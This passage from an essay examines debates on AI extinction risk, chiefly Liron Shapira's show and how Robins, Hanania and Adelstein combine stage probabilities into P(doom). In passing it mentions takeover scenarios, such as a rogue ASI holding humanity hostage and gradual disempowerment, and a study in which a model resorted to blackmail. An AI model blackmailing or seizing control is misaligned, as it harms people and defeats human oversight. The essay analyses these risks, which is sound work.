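A year later he tried a much shorter format at LessOnline, a Berkeley conference for readers and writers of rationalist blogs. Shapira (2026) defended three claims for fifteen minutes each: godlike ASI is coming soon, we won't align the first ASIs, and even with aligned ASI the equilibrium is lethal. Challengers came up one at a time, and the next one took over when half the audience raised their flags. He needs the third claim only if he's wrong about the second, so the three don't quite form a chain.

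The argument about timing was partly over what "soon" means. A challenger named Igor doubted that AI would become efficient enough before 2032. Shapira was happy to count 2032 as "soon", and said that even 2050 would be pretty soon.

On alignment, an attendee named Ishan pointed out that a model starts blank, with no inclination to kill anyone, and asked why anyone should expect training to put a hidden one there. Shapira compared the situation to the Earth before life. He thinks things naturally end up at AI that copies itself and grabs resources, just as they once ended up at biological life. Ishan said he saw no good evidence for that, and the flags went up just as Shapira began to answer.

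The last round went badly for Shapira. He assumed that at least five powers would each have an obedient ASI, and three challengers in a row disputed this. William argued that the first lab to build an aligned ASI would be a month or more ahead, long enough for a godlike ASI to stop its rivals and keep the peace. Ishan, on his second try, couldn't see how so many people would get one. Marius said Shapira wasn't entitled to assume several powers just because it made his case easier. When Marius asked whether a single winner was the most likely outcome, Shapira said he hadn't thought about it and could go either way.

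The audience found this serious gap in one of his three main claims in less than fifteen minutes. In an ordinary episode the guest spends most of the time defending their own exits, so Shapira's assumptions get less attention. At LessOnline he had to defend his own claims, but he learned much less about what anyone else believed. Nobody gave a P(doom), and most challengers had only a few minutes to explain themselves. A man who thought a very intelligent AI would value human life had to raise this under alignment, because none of the three claims was about morality.

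In July 2025, Eneasz Brodski, Zuber's co-host on The Bayesian Conspiracy, had suggested another way to shorten the train. He told Shapira that he felt "a little bit of train fatigue" when an episode went through every stop. He thought it better to pick a guest's one or two biggest stops and let regular viewers piece together the rest from other episodes. Shapira called this a good point and said that maybe he should find out a guest's main stops beforehand.

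The plan works if guests know what their main stops are. Israetel did, and his second debate was better because it skipped most of what the first had covered. But Destiny took 52 minutes to work out where he got off, and Vardi rethought his doom scenario at about the same point in his episode. Guests like them find the crux by going through the stops at length.

### Who changes their mind

When he spoke to Brodski, Shapira could name one guest whose estimate of the probability of doom he had raised. The increase was five percentage points, and he called it his greatest victory. The guest was almost certainly Liam Robins, who went from 3% to 8%, a change Shapira described as "actually huge". Usually the guest's estimate doesn't change at all, and Shapira settles for a record of their position.

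Destiny has since shifted his view, as Robins did. Robins was a student, and Destiny said at the start that he didn't have much of an opinion, so Shapira may be able to shift the views of people who haven't yet taken a public position. Two cases are too few to be sure. Brodski also doubted that anyone should expect a change within one conversation, since it had taken him months to stop being a theist. If other people change their minds as slowly, asking for the number again after an hour or two will miss most of the effect.

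Shapira has changed his own views too. He said the biggest change since he started the show was probably on gradual disempowerment, though he wondered whether he was biased and seeing a slippery slope that wasn't there. An episode with David Duvenaud persuaded him, and he described it as more of an interview than a debate. He also changed his views after a debate, writing that Quintin Pope's arguments in 2023 forced him to update, though he stayed on the train.

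### Whether the host can draw a fair map

Shapira has an obvious conflict because he defends one side while recording everyone else's position. He responds that he estimates more than half of what he says in a debate is restating the guest's view and working out what it implies, so that the guest can correct him. Pinning down a position can take him the whole two hours, and he explains why he disagrees only after that. The episode with Israetel fits this account quite well, since Shapira kept summarizing and asking whether he had it right, and Israetel had plenty of room to answer.

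Guests often leave happy, and according to Shapira, they and their fans think they won, while his own audience thinks he did. He compared this to a hologram toy in which everyone sees the picture they expect. The split suggests that guests feel fairly treated, but also that committed viewers aren't learning much. Shapira says he debates for the undecided viewers, who he believes shift a little with each episode.

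Shapira also calls himself a "camper", after the video game player who stays in one spot and shoots whoever comes past. Zuber said this isn't a scout mindset, which means trying to see what is there rather than defending a position. Shapira replied that he tries to keep a scout mindset too, but that the world needs campers right now.

A bigger problem is that Shapira chooses the questions, so a guest whose main fear falls outside them can look like an optimist. When Vardi said he was worried that tech corporations, rather than AI, would doom us, Shapira told him that was fine to worry about but wasn't what he was asking. Shapira gave Vardi plenty of time on unemployment but treated it as a separate subject from extinction, although Duvenaud had already persuaded him that the two were connected.

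Shapira also presses people to raise their estimates of the probability of doom. He pressed Destiny three times to go to 1% or higher, cheered when Destiny said 5%, and then told him that 5% was the lower edge of the "sane zone" and that 2% would have been an insane bet. Destiny's whole increase may have been sincere, but some of it could have been politeness.

The map is therefore a more reliable record of people's reasons than of their probability estimates. Readers can check a transcript to see whether Shapira stated a guest's argument correctly, but they can't learn from it what probability Destiny would have given a neutral interviewer. It would help if someone other than Shapira collected each guest's estimate in writing before the episode and again a few months later.

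## Turning the stops into a probability, and the objections

Shapira's list doesn't include probabilities. Liam Robins, the student who debated him at Manifest, assigned probabilities to most of the eleven claims and combined them into a P(doom). He published the result in June 2025, revised it later that month, changed it again on Shapira's show in July, and reworked it completely in August 2026.

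| Claim | Early June 2025 | July 2025 | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. AGI isn't coming soon | 15% | 15% | 5% |
| 2. AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3. AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 4. Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| 5. We have a safe AI development process | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| 6. AI capabilities will rise at a manageable pace | with claim 5 | with claim 5 | with claim 5 |
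| 7. AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 8. Superalignment is a tractable problem | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 9. Once we solve superalignment, we'll enjoy peace | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 10. Unaligned ASI will spare us | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| **P(doom) from the claims alone** | 30.63% | 37.5% | 42.22% |
| **P(doom) after outside evidence** | 2.76% | 3.38%, then 8% | 17.42% |

Robins took "soon" to mean by 2040, and claim 5 to mean that people would spot a misaligned AGI and stop it in time. He gave no number to claim 11, the complaint about epistemology, because he thought it counted equally against very high and very low estimates.

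### From ten numbers to one

The obvious way to combine the numbers is to multiply the chances of staying on the train. The product has to exclude claim 9, which matters only if alignment succeeds. The numbers from early June 2025 give 0.85 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.99, or about 18.5%. Robins got 30.63%.

Robins presents the combination as a flowchart without explaining it in words, but one arrangement reproduces his totals for all three dates to within a hundredth of a percentage point. In this arrangement, exits at claims 1, 2, 5 and 10 are final. Someone who gets off at claim 3, 4, 7 or 8 has avoided an AI takeover but still has to get past claim 9, where Robins sees a 20% chance that things go badly anyway. About 61% of the probability reaches claim 9 this way, and a fifth of that adds 12 points to the 18.5%.

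This is better than a plain chain because it includes a second route to doom. Oddly, though, it gives an ASI made good by its intelligence the same 20% chance of disaster as one that merely obeys its owners. That alone adds five percentage points to the probability of doom, and someone who really believed claim 4 would probably subtract most of them.

Robins's figure for claim 7 is the sum of 2% for an AI with no goals of its own, 40% for one aligned by default, and 8% for one that is misaligned but has no wish to expand. He told Shapira that he cut the 40% to 15% after reading Anthropic's agentic misalignment paper, which reported the blackmail experiment. This cut raised his P(doom), based on the claims alone, to 37.5%.

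### Three discounts for outside evidence

Robins treated this figure as what he would believe without consulting other people's opinions. He then multiplied it by three numbers. He used 0.75 because past predictions of humanity's doom had failed, and 0.2 because superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, had given an average estimate of 0.12% in a 2023 study. He used 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials were behaving as if there was no great danger. The result was 0.3063 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 2.76%.

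He called these numbers Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies a claim's odds, which are the probability that it's true divided by the probability that it's false. A probability of 30.63% corresponds to odds of about 0.44 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.09, the product of his three factors, gives about 0.04 to 1, or a probability of about 3.8%.

The mistake changes the result by only a percentage point here, but the error would be far larger for someone who started out more worried. A person who was 99% sure of doom would drop to 9% by Robins's method and to 90% by the correct one. A commenter noticed soon after Robins published that nobody could get a result above 9% with his method, whatever they thought about the eleven claims.

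In the July debate, Shapira went after the factors one by one. On the failed predictions, he pointed out that people would see the same clean record whether or not extinction was coming in 2027. Robins conceded that this wasn't properly a Bayes factor, though he kept a discount of 0.8. On superforecasters, Shapira cited an estimate of 32% for AI catastrophe from Samotsvety, a well-regarded forecasting group, and Robins moved from 0.2 to 0.4. (The 2023 figure was also less representative than it looked, because the researchers had sought out forecasters who were skeptical of AI risk.)

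Robins raised the last factor from 0.6 to 0.7. He had argued that people with inside knowledge would raise the alarm, so Shapira read him endorsements of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* from former national security officials. Together these changes raised his estimate from 3% to 8%, and Shapira accepted him as a borderline case for the "sane zone" of 10–90%. Had Robins correctly multiplied odds, as Shapira had explained earlier in the episode, he would have reached 12%, which is inside that range.

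Shapira also objected to having a separate category of discounts. Robins had picked three considerations that all lowered his estimate, and Shapira thought he and Robins could easily find others that raised it. The discounts also involve some double counting, since superforecasters presumably already know about the failed predictions.

Shapira and Robins mostly agreed about the stops. Shapira gave "Intelligence yields moral goodness" 2%, while Robins gave it 30%, but Shapira found most of Robins's other numbers reasonable. If that one number is changed to 2% in Robins's July calculation, the claims alone give a 46% probability of doom, close to Shapira's own 50%. They disagreed mainly about how far to defer to other people, which isn't one of the stops.

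By August 2026, Robins had decided that his Bayes factors were "completely wrong". In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why*, he dropped the factors for the failed predictions and the calm insiders, and averaged his own estimate of 42.22% with the superforecasters' median of 0.88%, giving theirs 60% of the weight. Their figure was for an AI catastrophe by 2050 that killed at least a tenth of humanity.

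His changes to the individual claims explain little of the jump, since under the old method they would have raised his estimate only from 3.38% to 3.8%. Robins admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary and that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same weights gives about 5% instead of 17%. He distrusts superforecasters partly because they had given only a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. That's a good reason to defer to them less, but it doesn't determine how much less.

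### When small doubts accumulate

Someone can find none of the objections convincing and still doubt the argument for doom, because small chances of being right to get off accumulate over many stops. With ten independent stops and a 10% chance of being right to get off at each, the chance of reaching the end is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. With 83 independent stops and a 1% chance at each, it's about 43%. For the chance of reaching the end to be at least 50%, the chance of being right to get off can average at most 6.7% per stop with ten stops, or 0.8% with all 83.

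Hanania makes this the center of his case against doom in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*. He argues that skeptics need only one of their arguments to be right, so ten arguments that each have a 20% chance of being true give an 89% chance that the doomers are wrong. He then lists eight views of his own, with probabilities he admits he made up, ranging from 10% for AI being benevolent to 35% for AI research stalling indefinitely. Multiplying the chances that each view is wrong gives a 12% chance of doom.

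Hanania reduces his 12% estimate to 4% by allowing for the possibility that nothing can be done about doom, or that politics will prevent people from acting. The 4% is therefore the chance of doom that people could prevent. His P(doom) is still 12%, because that includes doom nobody can prevent.

He concedes that the eight views overlap. He suspects that having to program in power-seeking is just one way alignment could be easy, and that two of his doubts about intelligence are nearly the same. Merging each pair and keeping the higher number raises the 12% to 22%. He replies that there are more ways to split arguments up than to combine them. That's true, but splitting an argument shouldn't make it stronger. If there is a 30% chance that alignment is easy, naming six ways it could be easy only divides the 30% among them.

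When Hanania came on Doom Debates in June 2025, the episode gave seven of his eight arguments a chapter each, between four and nine minutes long. Taking the arguments one at a time is an awkward way to test his view, because he never claimed that any one of them was likely to be right. To rebut him, Shapira would have to show that each is very unlikely to be right, or that they are either all right or all wrong.

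In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, reached a lower number with only five steps. He gave a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents, 70% that ordinary training makes them safe enough, 70% that better alignment methods work if ordinary training fails, 60% that people see a near miss and shut AI down, and 20% that the AI couldn't defeat humanity anyway. The chance that none of these happens is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. He still considers this an appalling risk.

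Two of his steps are about stopping AI, not about whether it would be safe. If people build it and don't shut it down, his numbers give a 7% chance of doom. Shapira's estimate also rises on that assumption, from 50% to about 75%, so the two estimates remain far apart.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky's colleagues tend to distrust arguments of this form. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used an example from the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, while prediction markets gave him a 74% chance.

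Yudkowsky's main objection is that each probability must be conditional on all the earlier stages having happened. If Trump has won the early primaries, then Silver's picture of the Republican Party was wrong, so the later stages should look much easier. Yudkowsky thinks even people who know this rule don't adjust enough, because imagining a surprise changes their estimates less than experiencing one.

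Adelstein had read about the fallacy and said that he had conditioned each step on the failure of the others. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that Adelstein had gone far enough. The two alignment steps show how much this can matter. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that alignment is easy, in which case ordinary training and better methods each have a 90% chance of working, and a one-third chance that it's hard, in which case each has a 30% chance. Ordinary training then has a 70% chance of working overall, which matches Adelstein's estimate. But if it fails, alignment is probably hard, and the chance that better methods work falls to 43%. Using that figure instead of Adelstein's 70% for better methods raises his P(doom) from 2.6% to 4.9%.

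So the objection is right. In this example it nearly doubles the answer, but the new estimate is still much closer to Adelstein's old one than to Shapira's. Adelstein says his 70% already includes the adjustment, but a reader can't tell from the essay whether it does, and it's hard to prove that someone hasn't fully imagined a hypothetical.

Correlation between the stops works the same way. If ten doubts of 10% are independent, doom has a 35% chance. If they are perfectly correlated, so that either all the exits are open or none is, the chance is 90%. If no two can be true at once, the chance is 0%. The same ten answers are therefore compatible with anything from 0% to 90%. Many of the real doubts probably tend to be true together, since slow progress would leave more time for alignment research and for governments to react. This is why Shapira warned that his stops aren't independent events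 whose probabilities anyone can simply multiply. He guessed that an AI good at this kind of reasoning would use 11,000 densely connected stops.

Shapira's warning undermines the 35%, but it doesn't support his 50%. Someone who says the stops are too interdependent for their probabilities to be multiplied still needs another way to get an overall probability from them.

Yudkowsky also complains that people forget there may be several ways to reach an outcome. *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that, in Silver's case, Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the convention fight Silver had planned for in the sixth never took place. Harms lists routes to doom that Adelstein's five steps leave out, including gradual disempowerment and a single rogue ASI that holds humanity hostage with a weapon. Adelstein had estimated misuse and similar dangers separately, at about 8%, so his total is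 nearer 10%.

This reply works well against Adelstein's headline figure and the plain chain of 18.5%, but much less well against Robins, whose flowchart already has a second route. Adding routes to doom can also inflate the estimate, just as adding stages can shrink it. Harms himself offers a parody in which humanity has to survive ASI in each of the next hundred years. If the chance of survival is 99% each year, which sounds cautious, the chance of doom over the century is 63%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* discusses this reverse of Yudkowsky's fallacy.

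Yudkowsky's remaining complaint is that people avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. The complaint applies to Hanania, whose eight numbers are all at least 10%, but Robins gave 1% three times.

Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should reason in stages, which goes too far. His most "egregious" example was Jeff Kaufman's staged estimate of whether cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that he had conditioned his numbers properly. He also wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. That seems fair, since one surprising election is too little evidence that a forecasting method usually fails.

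### Who has to prove what

Asking skeptics where they get off the train puts most of the burden of proof on them. Shapira, who treats doom as the default, thinks it belongs there. Hanania thinks the side with the elaborate story has to show that it is plausible. He points out that people dismiss most science fiction as a forecast without explaining exactly where each book goes wrong. Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, starts from a different default, that AI is roughly a normal science, dangerous in the way that physics and biology are, though perhaps more so.

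Hanania's comparison is only partly fair. A novel makes a bad forecast because hundreds of details would all have to come true, whereas the argument for doom needs only a handful of general claims and doesn't depend on how the AI kills anyone. But he is right that those claims need support of their own, because a premise can be false even if nobody has refuted it.

A burden of proof determines who loses when nobody has proved anything. That's useful in a courtroom, but someone estimating a probability has to divide the remaining uncertainty between the possible outcomes. The usual guide is how often similar things have happened, but it's hard to decide what counts as similar. In 2025 Robins compared AI doom with all the other predictions that the world was ending. In 2026 he compared it with warnings from leading experts that their own field might cause human extinction, and the only other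 example he could think of was nuclear weapons. One other example can't support a strong default for or against doom, so Shapira has to defend his premises one at a time, as he does in the longer episodes.

A related worry is that someone who hears Shapira answer 83 objections may conclude that the case for doom can't be beaten, when they have mostly learned that he is well practiced. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn discussed this worry in the essay "On Those Undefeatable Arguments for AI Doom". Similarly, a well-read Marxist in 1930 could answer nearly any outsider's objection because Marxists had spent decades arguing over the same ones, but many of their predictions about capitalism still turned out wrong.

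But biologists can also answer nearly every objection to evolution, and they are right. Having a reply ready shows only that someone has heard the objection before. It's more useful to ask whether anything could change the estimate, and at several stops something has. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* cites AI progress as the reason for cutting its estimate for claim 1 from 15% to 5%. Robins also became more hopeful about claim 5, because a series of alarming but survivable incidents had made companies and governments pay attention. A run of small incidents doesn't rule out a sudden jump later, so he overstates the case when he says the year "disproved" the idea that AI would jump straight from harmless to lethal. Still, his estimate did move toward survival when the news was good.

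### What counts as doom

Robins is a total utilitarian, so he cares about the total amount of pleasure and suffering and doesn't mind who is in charge. If an aligned AI gradually took every important decision out of human hands and treated people well, he would call that a success. This is part of why he gives claim 9 as much as 80%.

Someone who counts a permanent loss of human control as doom can accept everything Robins believes about AI and still get a much higher P(doom). Suppose they think only half the futures that reach claim 9 leave people both safe and in control. In Robins's early June 2025 calculation, P(doom) from the claims alone then rises from 31% to 49%. Under this definition, "Unaligned ASI will spare us" also mostly stops working as an exit, because an ASI that keeps humans alive to study them has still taken over. This makes little difference to Robins, who gave that stop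 1%, but Israetel would lose one of his favorite stops.

The forecasters' numbers have the same problem. The 2023 study counted extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year for a million years. This definition would exclude a takeover by an ASI that kept eight billion people alive and comfortable. One participating forecaster later put his P(doom) at 20–30% but his probability of extinction below 5%. The 2026 survey that Robins used counted the death of a tenth of humanity, which still leaves out a bloodless takeover.

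Shapira defines doom by how much of the future's value is lost, which is the widest definition of all. Some of the gap between his 50% and the superforecasters' 0.88% therefore comes from their different definitions, and nobody has asked the same superforecasters for a probability using his.
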